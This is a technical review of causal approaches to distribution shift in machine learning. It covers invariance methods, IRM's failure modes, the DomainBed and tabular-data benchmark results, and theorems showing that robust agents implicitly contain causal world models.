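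According to Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, the result requires that a new environment neither act directly on $Y$ nor change the mechanism that links $Y$ to its causes. Suppose the second condition fails because a hospital begins treating its most exposed patients so intensively that they end up less ill than the others, and $Y:=-X_1+U$. The causal predictor's error rises from 1 to 5, while the ordinary predictor's rises only from 0.2 to 0.36 because the laboratory reading still tracks the illness. When there are hidden common causes, even the true causal coefficients fail some of the invariance tests that researchers use to find them, according to *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023).

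Interventions of unlimited strength are also rare. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that protecting against them is too conservative and costs accuracy when shifts are moderate or absent. Suppose the reading can only drift, so that $X_2:=Y+V+D$, where $D$ is independent random drift with variance at most $S$. The best worst-case predictor then has $w_2=1/(1.25+S)$ and $w_1=1-w_2$:

| Largest drift variance $S$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Error without drift | Error at the largest drift | Ordinary predictor at the largest drift |
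|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 3.75 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 2.60 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No limit |

*Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) describes ordinary least squares and the causal coefficients as two ends of a spectrum, each optimal for a different set of distributions. Anchor regression finds points in between. It penalizes prediction errors that vary with an "anchor", a variable such as location or batch that shifts the training data. For linear models, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that a penalty of strength $\gamma$ minimizes the worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as those the anchor causes, up to a size that $\gamma$ sets. The guarantee doesn't require knowing the causal coefficients, and it holds even if the anchor affects $Y$ directly.

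The worst-case argument is also weak evidence about average performance under the shifts that actually occur. In the toxin example, the causal predictor has five times the error of the ordinary one when nothing changes. If some hospitals have the old machine and some the inverted one, the causal predictor has the lower average error only if more than about 14% of patients are at hospitals with the inverted machine. Whether the extra error when nothing changes is acceptable depends on how common the shift is and how much harm the errors do, and a causal graph contains neither.

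In most pictures, the pixels are effects of the object being labelled, so a predictor can't use only the causes of $Y$. Wang and Veitch therefore look for the part of the input that spurious factors don't affect, such as damaged blood vessels in a photograph of a retina, which don't depend on the brightness of the room. When the label causes the input, a predictor based on this part is vulnerable only to changes in how common each label is. If no label becomes more than twice as common, the predictor's average loss can at most double. In other causal structures, even a perfectly invariant representation guarantees nothing. For example, Wang and Veitch consider predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful. Suppose cheerful people tend to write cheerful reviews and to rate reviews as helpful, and book buyers are more cheerful than electronics buyers. Then the same text can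 deserve a different prediction for books than for electronics.

### Why not train a huge model on every intervention?

Schölkopf and colleagues raise the objection to their own argument that a large network trained on a great many interventions might generalize to new ones without being given a causal model. They concede that AI has made much progress without treating its problems as causal, and that in the short term, bigger models trained on bigger datasets can often beat out-of-distribution benchmarks. They present causality as "an important complement" to scale.

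Their main reply is that the worst-case error may still be arbitrarily large if the data were not diverse enough. This is correct, but it applies to causal learners too. Trusting the exposure coefficient means assuming that the mechanism of the illness will stay the same, which nobody can check in advance either. The intensive treatment program shows how badly this assumption can fail. We also can't predict the error in practice from the worst case. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed almost all renditions from CLIP's training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half but stayed far above chance.

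Schölkopf and colleagues also argue that every model's generalization depends on assumptions, and that causal methods make theirs explicit. If the assumptions are valid, a learner that ignores them should do worse than one that uses them. This argument is most persuasive when data are scarce, because enough data from the right environments can lead ERM to the same predictor. They also point out that even a model that could handle every intervention in one environment might have to work in another with similar but not identical dynamics. If the model's knowledge were in separate, reusable parts, it would be easier to change only the parts that differ.

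They acknowledge that their alternative is far from working at scale. For images, a system would first have to discover the causal variables from pixels. Researchers don't agree on which aspects of data reveal causal relations, and often lack reliable algorithms that scale even for the cases they understand. Wang and Veitch note that in benchmark trials up to 2022, no method for learning invariant representations consistently beat ERM.

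The objection and the argument may also be compatible. In the toxin example, ERM on equal amounts of data from both machines produces exactly the causal predictor, so a huge model that withstands many interventions might do so because it has learned causal structure from them. A later theorem on robust agents supports a version of this idea under formal assumptions. Because of this possibility, a good OOD score alone can't refute the claim that robustness requires a causal model. Refuting it would require showing that the model is robust to a wide range of interventions and still lacks the causal knowledge.

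## Must a system that is robust to many shifts have learned a causal model?

Under certain assumptions, it must. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that anyone who knows how a sufficiently robust system behaves can work out a causal model of its environment from that behavior. The proof considers a system that knows what has changed and can use a different rule for each change, whereas the min-max argument concerned a single rule that has to work in every environment.

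### Same data, opposite answers

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are each 0 or 1, $Y$ is 1 in 60% of cases, and $X$ equals $Y$ 90% of the time whichever value $Y$ has. The task is to guess $Y$. When $X$ is 0, the chance that $Y$ is 1 is

$$P(Y=1\mid X=0)=\frac{0.6\times0.1}{0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0.9}=\frac{0.06}{0.42}\approx0.14$$

so the best guess is 0. Now someone sets $X$ to 0 in every case. If $Y$ causes $X$, this does not affect $Y$, which is still 1 in 60% of cases. If $X$ causes $Y$, then $Y$ responds to the new value of $X$ and is 1 in only 14% of cases.

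| After someone sets $X$ to 0 | $Y$ causes $X$ | $X$ causes $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that $Y=1$ | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Best guess | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the best guess | 60% | 86% |
| Accuracy of the other guess | 40% | 14% |

For example, suppose $Y$ is an illness. If $X$ is a test result, changing every report to "negative" does not change who is ill. If $X$ is exposure to a germ, preventing exposure prevents most of the illness. The original data are identical in the two cases, so a system that predicts correctly in both must have information about causes that those data lack.

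### Decisions, shifts and regret

Richens and Everitt describe a task using a causal graph with three kinds of node. Chance variables make up the environment. The agent observes some of these variables, $\mathrm{PA}_D$, and then chooses a decision $D$. The utility $U$ is a score that depends on the decision and the environment, such as 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. An "agent" is anything that makes such a choice, including an image classifier. Its policy $\pi(d\mid \mathrm{pa}_D)$ gives the probability of each decision for each observation.

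They model distribution shifts as *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value $v$ with $f(v)$, where $f$ does not depend on any other variable. Examples include setting $X$ to 0, moving an object ten pixels to the left, and swapping 0 and 1. They use this restricted kind because other interventions can presuppose part of the causal graph to be learned. For instance, making $Y$ depend on $X$ is impossible if $Y$ already causes $X$, since the graph would then contain a loop. A *mixture* of local interventions applies one at random, with fixed probabilities.

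The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses by not using the best policy:

$$\delta=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

In the first column of the table, an agent that guesses 0 has a regret of $0.6-0.4=0.2$.

### The three theorems

Let $\Sigma$ be the set of all mixtures of local interventions, and let $\pi^*_\sigma$ be an optimal policy after shift $\sigma$. The first theorem states that, for almost all tasks that meet the assumptions, the collection of optimal policies

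$$\{\pi^*_\sigma(d\mid \mathrm{pa}_D)\}_{\sigma\in\Sigma}$$

determines the causal graph $G$ and the joint distribution $P$ over all direct and indirect causes of the utility. The exceptions require exact coincidences. For example, a variable might change only how much the utility varies and never its average, so that no decision depends on it.

The second theorem relaxes the requirement of perfection. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every shift in $\Sigma$, its policies determine an approximate model $P'$ with

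$$\big|P'(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)-P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)\big|\le\gamma(\delta)$$

for each variable given its direct causes. The bound $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows linearly while $\delta$ is small. The approximate graph may omit weak causal links.

The third theorem states the converse, that an accurate causal model that includes all common causes is enough to compute an optimal policy for any shift and for any utility that depends on the modeled variables. If the model's probabilities are off by at most a small $\epsilon$, the regret grows linearly with $\epsilon$. Together, the theorems imply that a causal model is both necessary and sufficient for low regret under all these shifts.

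### Reading probabilities from choices

The first theorem may seem surprising because an agent makes choices but doesn't report probabilities. The proof infers the probabilities from the mixture at which the agent's choice changes.

Suppose $Y$ causes $X$ in the example, and the agent has to guess $Y$ without seeing $X$. With probability $q$ someone sets $X$ to 0, and otherwise they set $Y$ to 0. The chance that $Y$ is 1 is $0.6q$, so the best guess changes from 0 to 1 when $q$ passes $0.5/0.6\approx0.83$. An outsider who doesn't know the 0.6 can recover it by varying $q$, seeing where the agent's guess changes, and calculating $0.5/0.83\approx0.6$. Repeating this with $X$ set to 1 gives the same switching point, so $X$ has no effect on $Y$.

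If $X$ causes $Y$, the agent guesses 0 when $X$ is always set to 0. The outsider therefore mixes that intervention with one that sets $Y$ to 1. The guess changes when the first intervention has probability $q\approx0.58$, so the probability that $Y$ is 0 when $X$ is set to 0 is $0.5/0.58\approx0.86$. A similar test with $X$ set to 1 gives a probability of 0.93 that $Y$ is 1, compared with 0.14 when $X$ is set to 0, so $X$ affects $Y$. In a larger graph, the proof starts with the direct causes of utility and works backwards through their causes.

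### What the assumptions exclude

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The agent knows which shift has occurred | Classifiers that receive only a picture |
| Regret is low under every mixture of local interventions on the environment | Systems that are robust to some shifts only, such as new cameras |
| The decision does not affect utility by changing the environment | Robots, self-driving cars and most medical treatment |
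| The best policy is not the same in every environment | Tasks in which one fixed policy is always best |

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To judge their risks correctly, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

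They argue that knowing the shift only makes the task easier. An agent that does well without this information could do just as well with it by ignoring it, so the theorem would cover that agent too. This is correct, but in many tasks no such agent can exist. Suppose someone sets $X$ to 0 and sets $Y$ sometimes to 0 and sometimes to 1. An agent that predicts $Y$ from $X$ alone has the same input in both cases, so its regret must be at least 0.5 in one of them. An ordinary image classifier faces the same problem if the interventions can replace any picture with a blank one. The theorem doesn't imply that a classifier with good accuracy on sketches or at new hospitals has learned a causal model, because such a classifier is far less robust than the theorem requires.

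An agent that doesn't know the shift can try to infer it. The planning method in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) tracks the probability of each possible shift, along with the state of the environment. But it starts with a causal model, so it doesn't show whether an agent could do as well without one.

The required set of shifts is also very large, since it includes interventions on variables that the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model, but they don't prove this.

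### When decisions change the environment

The third assumption in the table excludes most tasks in which an agent acts on the world. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that the result can hold without this assumption. "Mediation" means that a decision affects utility through the environment. For example, a sprinkler controller scores points when the grass is wet and loses points for using water. Turning on the sprinkler wets the grass, and so does rain, which depends on the month.

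Mediation complicates the method of switching points, because a change in the agent's choice could reflect either how the environment works or how the decision affects it. In an earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, Ceriscioli and Mohan separate the two by assuming that the outsider already knows part of the graph, namely which variables the decision affects directly, what else causes those variables, and the probabilities involved. In the sprinkler example, the outsider must already know how rain and the sprinkler together wet the grass. The algorithm can then work out the rest, such as how rain depends on the month.

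The workshop version therefore drops the assumption of no mediation and instead assumes that the outsider has partial causal knowledge. It also requires optimal policies, whereas Richens and Everitt's second theorem allows small errors. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, leaves the causal beliefs of imperfect agents to future work.

### What a policy contains

The theorems concern the information in an agent's policies, not how the agent computes them. A table listing the best decision for every shift would satisfy the first theorem, and an outsider could recover the causal graph from it, although the table does no causal reasoning. The word "model" can therefore mislead. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the related term "world model" is ambiguous and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

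A stricter test is to examine the network's intermediate layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) defines a world model in terms of these layers, so an experimenter can try to read the model from them and alter it there. Richens and Everitt cite an earlier experiment of this kind on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the experimenters altered the network's internal record of the board, its predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike those in training.

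A second theorem about policies concerns new goals instead of new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue long sequences of subgoals in one environment. Let $p$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. If the agent's chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible for every goal of up to $n$ subgoals, an outsider can estimate $p$ from its choices with an error of at most

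$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 with 51 subgoals and 0.05 with 201. The outsider offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as having the action work at most 20 times in 50 attempts or more than 20 times, and notes which one it pursues. In a simulation with 20 states, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment.

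This kind of world model contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorems. It predicts what follows each action, which is enough to plan for any goal in an unchanged environment. But as Richens and colleagues point out, it generally doesn't represent whether one variable causes another at the same moment. Coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals, because an agent also needs to know this, as the example with $X$ and $Y$ shows.

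### Can a fixed dataset teach causes?

The theorems also leave open how an agent might acquire a causal model. If pre-training produced an agent with low regret under all the shifts, that agent would have learned a causal model from pre-training. The theorems support the claim that robustness requires causal knowledge, but they don't show that the usual remedies can't supply it.

They do limit what training data can achieve. Data on $X$ and $Y$ from one environment can't show which causes which without further assumptions, so no training method can guarantee the right answer after every shift. Richens and Everitt add that unlabeled data from a new environment could help. Suppose we know that someone has set $Y$ to 1. If $Y$ causes $X$, the share of cases with $X=1$ rises from 58% to 90%, and if $X$ causes $Y$, it stays at 58%. We can see this difference without observing $Y$.

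Large models learn mostly by predicting a fixed collection of text or images. Some AI safety researchers argue that this leaves them *causally confused*, meaning they mistake correlations for causes, and that a larger collection wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the data record umbrellas and road accidents but not rain. In a rainy city, accidents happen on 30% of the days when people carry umbrellas. In a sunny city, where many people use umbrellas for shade, the figure is 10%. A model trained with ERM on equal numbers of umbrella days from both cities predicts a rate of 20%, which is wrong for both, even though both are in the training data. The confusion does more harm if the model has to recommend a policy, because it might recommend banning umbrellas, which wouldn't prevent any accidents.

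A large network may be able to infer variables missing from the data. Web pages often contain place names and dates, so the network could learn a separate rate for each city, or even infer whether it rained. This would correct its predictions, but correlations alone can't always confirm that the inferred variable is the true cause. Text also describes causes directly. To predict the next sentence of a road safety report, a model has to learn that rain makes roads slippery, and people also learn most of their science by reading. Skeptics answer that a model may repeat such facts without using them in its own decisions, and that people also learn by experimenting in childhood.

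Fine-tuning could remove the confusion or replace the old correlations with those of the new environment. Training in which the model acts and sees the results is more likely to remove it, since the model's actions are interventions. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) similarly traces language models' difficulty with "what if" questions to training data that record only what happened. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a model can learn from other people's interventions and how much it has to learn from its own.

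### Learning from other people's experiments

A fixed dataset can contain records of experiments. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network can learn to experiment purely by imitating such records. Each episode linked five variables in a new random causal graph. A programmed expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, then chose the best intervention for maximizing one of them. The network was trained only to predict the expert's actions.

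In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network run its own experiments on graphs in which the strongest influence on E was D or passed through D. It still earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched simple rules based on correlations or on the largest change seen so far. The network had learned a method for discovering causes that worked on a causal link absent from its training.

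Explanations helped in harder tasks. In one, the rewarded object differed from the others in color, shape and texture at once, so the examples couldn't show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape chose by shape when these features no longer occurred together, and the same was true for color and texture. Language can therefore supply information that resolves a perfect spurious correlation.

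Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it. They prompted it with four worked examples in which the relevant feature was always one of two, such as color or shape. It could then discover by experiment that the third feature was relevant in a new case, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

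These results show that passive training can teach a system to find causes. They don't show that it produces the robustness that Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes, because the network had to experiment in each new environment before it could act well, which the doctor on the new ward can't do. The graphs were also small, and Lampinen and colleagues still expect training with active experience to work better in general.

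### Evidence from trained networks

Later experiments give mixed evidence about whether ordinary training leads to causal knowledge. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) took a language-model architecture trained on real games of Othello and chess and tested it on sequences of random legal moves. They inferred a causal structure for each sequence from the network's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier move influences a prediction. The network tended to predict legal moves when this structure was clear and illegal ones when it wasn't. That fits the idea that causal structure supports generalization, but some sequences may be harder than others, which would make both the structure less clear and the predictions worse.

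*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) reports a clearer failure in an artificial world. Each variable gets a value from its direct causes, and the sign of that value then flips with a small probability, such as 10%. The variable's effects depend on the value after any flip, so they reveal whether a flip occurred. The network trains on sequences that list the variables in random order, except that the causes of one chosen variable always come before it. Some of that variable's effects may come before it too.

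Suppose the causes give a value of 1, which is flipped to −1 with probability 0.1, and the effects show whether it was flipped. A network that uses the effects can predict the value after flipping perfectly. One that uses only the causes does best by predicting $0.9-0.1=0.8$, with an average squared error of 0.36. Training therefore favours the network that uses effects. But Arpit tested networks against the value before flipping, where the network that uses effects has an error of $0.1\times2^2=0.4$ and the one that uses only causes has an error of $0.2^2=0.04$. His trained networks showed the same pattern, with lower training error and higher test error when they could use effects. A larger network or more data of the same kind wouldn't remove the training advantage of using effects. Always listing causes before effects in training didn't solve the problem, since the networks still did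 badly when the order changed at test time.

How serious this failure is depends on the question. Someone who wants to know the variable's actual value should use its effects, just as a doctor uses symptoms to diagnose a disease. Using them is a mistake when the question is what the causes alone would produce, or when someone has tampered with the effects. Ordinary training data seldom distinguish these questions, and many tests don't either. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on causality in language models, finds that researchers have given limited attention to interventions and counterfactuals.

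## Do methods built on causal ideas do better in practice?

In most comparisons so far, methods designed to find causal relations have not beaten ordinary training on shifted data. They should beat it if robustness depends on causal knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether the methods, their assumptions or the tests are at fault.

### Looking for relations that stay the same

Most of these methods compare data from several environments and keep the features that predict the label in the same way in all of them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced an early version, invariant causal prediction, in 2016. It tries every subset of the input variables and looks for subsets where the same regression fits every environment and its errors have the same distribution in each.

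In the toxin example, suppose a second hospital has the inverted machine and patients whose exposure varies more. A regression on exposure has the same slope and spread of errors at both hospitals, but a regression on the laboratory reading has a positive slope at one and a negative slope at the other. The method would therefore select exposure.

Arjovsky and colleagues point out several limits. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give more than a million. The method assumes linear relations, and it fails if the noise in the label differs between environments. It also needs variables that have a place in a causal graph, and single pixels don't.

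Their alternative, invariant risk minimization (IRM), learns its own features. Let $\Phi$ turn an input into features, let $w$ be a classifier that uses them, and let $R^e$ be the average loss in environment $e$. IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The constraint requires the same classifier to be the best one in every training environment. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. The best weight for "green background" then differs between the countries, so features that include the background violate the constraint.

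Solving this exactly is hard because every constraint contains an optimization of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a simpler version, IRMv1, in which $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself and $w$ is a single number that multiplies it:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The penalty is positive if scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

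The standard demonstration is Colored MNIST, where color predicts the label in training and the relationship then reverses at test time. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce it to two binary inputs, the digit's shape and its color. ERM predicts from color, the more reliable input in training, and is right only 10% of the time after the reversal. IRM ignores color because color's reliability varies between the training environments, and it is still right 75% of the time.

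### How the invariance penalty can fail

Two environments may not be enough. Take the old machine from the toxin example and the less sensitive one with $X_2:=0.5Y+V$. The causal predictor $X_1$ satisfies IRM's constraint, but so does $X_2-0.5X_1$:

| Predictor | Error, old machine | Error, less sensitive machine | Average | Error, inverted machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
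| $X_2-0.5X_1$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 10.5 |

The two predictors have the same average training error, so IRM's objective doesn't distinguish them. Data from a third machine with any other sensitivity would rule out the second predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM works for a family of linear problems, but only with enough environments that differ in the right ways.

Kamath and colleagues found a different failure, which can persist even with infinitely many training environments. In their example, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while color agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. They compare ERM, exact IRM, and IRM with the single multiplier $w$. The figures are half the average squared error:

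| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Color agrees only 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a single multiplier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version does worse than ERM after the reversal. Its constraint checks one number per environment, which shows whether rescaling all the predictions together would help. A predictor can pass this check by being overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. In this example, only the confidence levels are worse, because all three methods follow shape and make the same yes-or-no decisions.

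Finite data are also a problem, because a predictor that is exactly invariant in the underlying distributions will look slightly non-invariant in any sample from them. Kamath and colleagues call IRM "extremely fragile to sampling".

They also describe an example by Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) in which the training environments barely overlap. A network can then detect which environment an input comes from and use a separate rule for each. Such a network nearly minimizes the IRMv1 objective and nearly matches true IRM in training, but it does no better than ERM far from the training environments.

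### DomainBed

These counterexamples show that IRM can fail, but they don't measure how often it does. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) ran the best-known empirical comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built a test suite called DomainBed because earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. It covers 14 algorithms and seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, rotated digits and camera-trap pictures. For each dataset, they held out one domain at a time and trained on the others. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and held-out domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total.

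They chose among the 20 combinations in three ways: by accuracy on held-back data from the training domains, on each training domain left out in turn, or on data from the test domain. The third way shows what an algorithm could achieve with ideal settings, but it isn't a fair test.

The table includes two methods besides ERM and IRM. VREx penalizes differences in loss between environments. CORAL, which isn't a causal method, gives the features the same mean and covariance in every domain.

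| Algorithm | Average, settings from training domains | Average, settings from a left-out domain | Average, settings from test domain | Colored MNIST, settings from training domains | Colored MNIST, settings from test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% | 52.0% | 67.7% |
| VREx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% | 51.8% | 67.0% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% | 51.5% | 58.6% |

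Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point. In their own figures, CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points when the settings are chosen using a left-out domain, but they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. CORAL's good performance fits poorly with the theory behind IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues had argued that matching feature distributions enforces the wrong kind of invariance, because the distribution of a true cause can differ between environments.

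The Colored MNIST columns explain part of IRM's poor result. IRM is about ten points ahead of ERM when settings are chosen on the test domain, but the lead disappears when they are chosen on the training domains. Color helps in most of the training domains, so settings that let the network use color do better on validation data from those domains. IRM can therefore find the invariant rule, but an engineer without data from the new environment may not be able to tell which settings produce it.

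In DomainBed, every algorithm, even ordinary training (ERM), started from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and used standard augmentation, except on the digit datasets. Replacing a smaller pre-trained network with the ResNet-50 improved ERM by 3.7 points on average, more than any specialized algorithm did. Augmentation added only 0.5 points overall, though about five on the camera-trap pictures, but pre-training had already used augmented images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that among models pre-trained on ImageNet, accuracy in new domains depends mainly on ImageNet accuracy.

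This design makes the comparison realistic but harder to interpret, because pre-training may have given the networks information about the test domains, as with CLIP and sketches. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) therefore recommends pre-training without labels or training from scratch, and testing on several new domains at once.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that specialized algorithms still don't consistently beat ERM in fair comparisons. The exceptions are ensemble methods such as SWAD, which averages a network's weights from different points in training and beats ERM by a large margin. Vuong and colleagues argue that penalties for invariance or alignment can remove information about the label that a new domain requires, while combining several models tends to preserve more of it. With only a few training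 domains, nobody can check whether a feature that looks dispensable will be needed in a new one.

### Predicting from causes alone

A causal method could also fail because it does not find the causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoid this problem by choosing the causes by hand. They use 16 prediction tasks from tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, where each column has a clear meaning. Each table is divided into domains, so a model can be trained on some groups of people or institutions and tested on others.

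For each task, they consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, then sorted the columns by their likely causal relationship to the outcome. *Causal* features almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them. *Arguably causal* features include the causal ones and any others that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may affect them too. *Anti-causal* features are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

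In the diabetes task, for example, education and past smoking count as causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure is anti-causal, because diabetes raises the risk of it. The strict criterion leaves few features:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
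| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for robustness on each set of features, about 42,000 models in all. They chose settings by accuracy in the training domains, then tested the models in both those domains and new ones.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training domain and the new domain, within the margin of error. They also often lost less accuracy in the new domain than models that used only causal features, and the difference was significant in seven tasks. The causal models clearly lost less only when predicting death in hospital, where they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

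In seven tasks the causal models did little except predict the more common outcome. These models had so few features that their results partly reflect the loss of information. The arguably causal sets, which are a fairer test, did better than the strictly causal ones, and in 15 tasks their loss of accuracy in new domains was indistinguishable from that of models with all features. But they didn't beat the full set in any task. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains, much as the laboratory reading improved predictions in the toxin example as long as the machine stayed the same.

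On the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM and four related methods, which try to find causes automatically, did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction, another such method, identified any causes in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its results.

Because some of their classifications might be wrong, they repeated the tests with single features added or removed and with 500 random subsets of features for each task. A subset beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. All the better subsets omitted the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, even though that skill is surely a cause of getting it right.

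Nastl and Hardt don't think their results contradict causal theory. They doubt that its conditions, unlimited changes in the features and a stable mechanism behind the outcome, hold in such tables. They note that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. They also suggest that using all the features works because, if domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the most accurate predictor for one domain is the most accurate for all.

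### How much does the 2025 reply answer?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the study didn't test what causal theory predicts. They reexamined income, public health coverage and voting, three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models. Many of the features labeled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, while many other features had a nearly constant relation to it. They argue that a causal mechanism should stay the same across domains, so either the labels were wrong or unmeasured variables affected both the features and the outcome.

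They also ran a simulation with a causal feature $x$ and other features $r$:

$$y=ax+s\,b^{\top}r+\text{noise}$$

In training, $s=1$. If $s$ is still 1 in the test, the full model, which uses all the features, predicts better than the causal model, which uses $x$ alone. If $s=-1$, the causal model predicts better. For example, suppose $x$ and $r$ are independent and both $b^{\top}r$ and the noise have variance 1. The full model's squared error is then 1 when $s=1$ and 5 when $s=-1$, while the causal model's is 2 in both cases.

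The reanalysis offers a good explanation of why the causal models did worse. The simulation adds less, because its result follows from the choice of $s$. As written, the formula also computes $y$ from $r$, so $r$ acts as a cause whose effect changes sign. The simulation therefore shows that dropping unstable features helps, whether or not they are causes.

Machlanski and colleagues also leave out a third explanation for the unstable "causal" features, that the causal effects themselves differ between places, as with class sizes. Their central point, that the assumptions of causal generalization failed in these data, is close to what Nastl and Hardt had already concluded. The reply defends the theory but gives an engineer little reason to prefer causal features in similar tables. Choosing features whose relation to the outcome is stable might work better, but it requires data from several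 domains and may select effects of the outcome as well as its causes. Machlanski and colleagues accept much of this. They write that non-causal relations can be stable and that causal theory is more than a rule for selecting features.

### Tests in which nothing reverses

A model that relies on a spurious feature does worse than one that ignores it only if the shift is large enough. In the example of the blurry cats and dogs, the outline is right 85% of the time, and the setting is right 90% of the time in training. If the setting's accuracy drops to 87% in a new city, following the setting is still the better rule. Following the outline is better only if the setting's accuracy falls below 85%.

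On this basis, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular tests can't reveal an advantage for causal methods. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the argument with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of these show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. But it will score well on a test set from another hospital if that set also consists mainly of treated patients.

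The researchers found this weakness in many image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. They advise against averaging scores over datasets, since the average can hide the few tests that matter. *OoD Bench* (2022) similarly distinguishes shifts that bring new kinds of input from shifts in a correlation. The first kind dominates most of the older datasets, and Colored MNIST is the usual example of the second.

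Averaging over domains within one dataset can mislead in the same way. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods do well on the two Colored MNIST domains where color mostly agrees with the label and collapse on the third, where the correlation is reversed. The 52% averages in DomainBed therefore combine very different results. Adding a training domain where color agrees with the label 70% of the time did not solve the problem. Adding one where the correlation is reversed brought accuracy on the worst domain much closer to the rest, as data from the inverted machine did in the toxin example.

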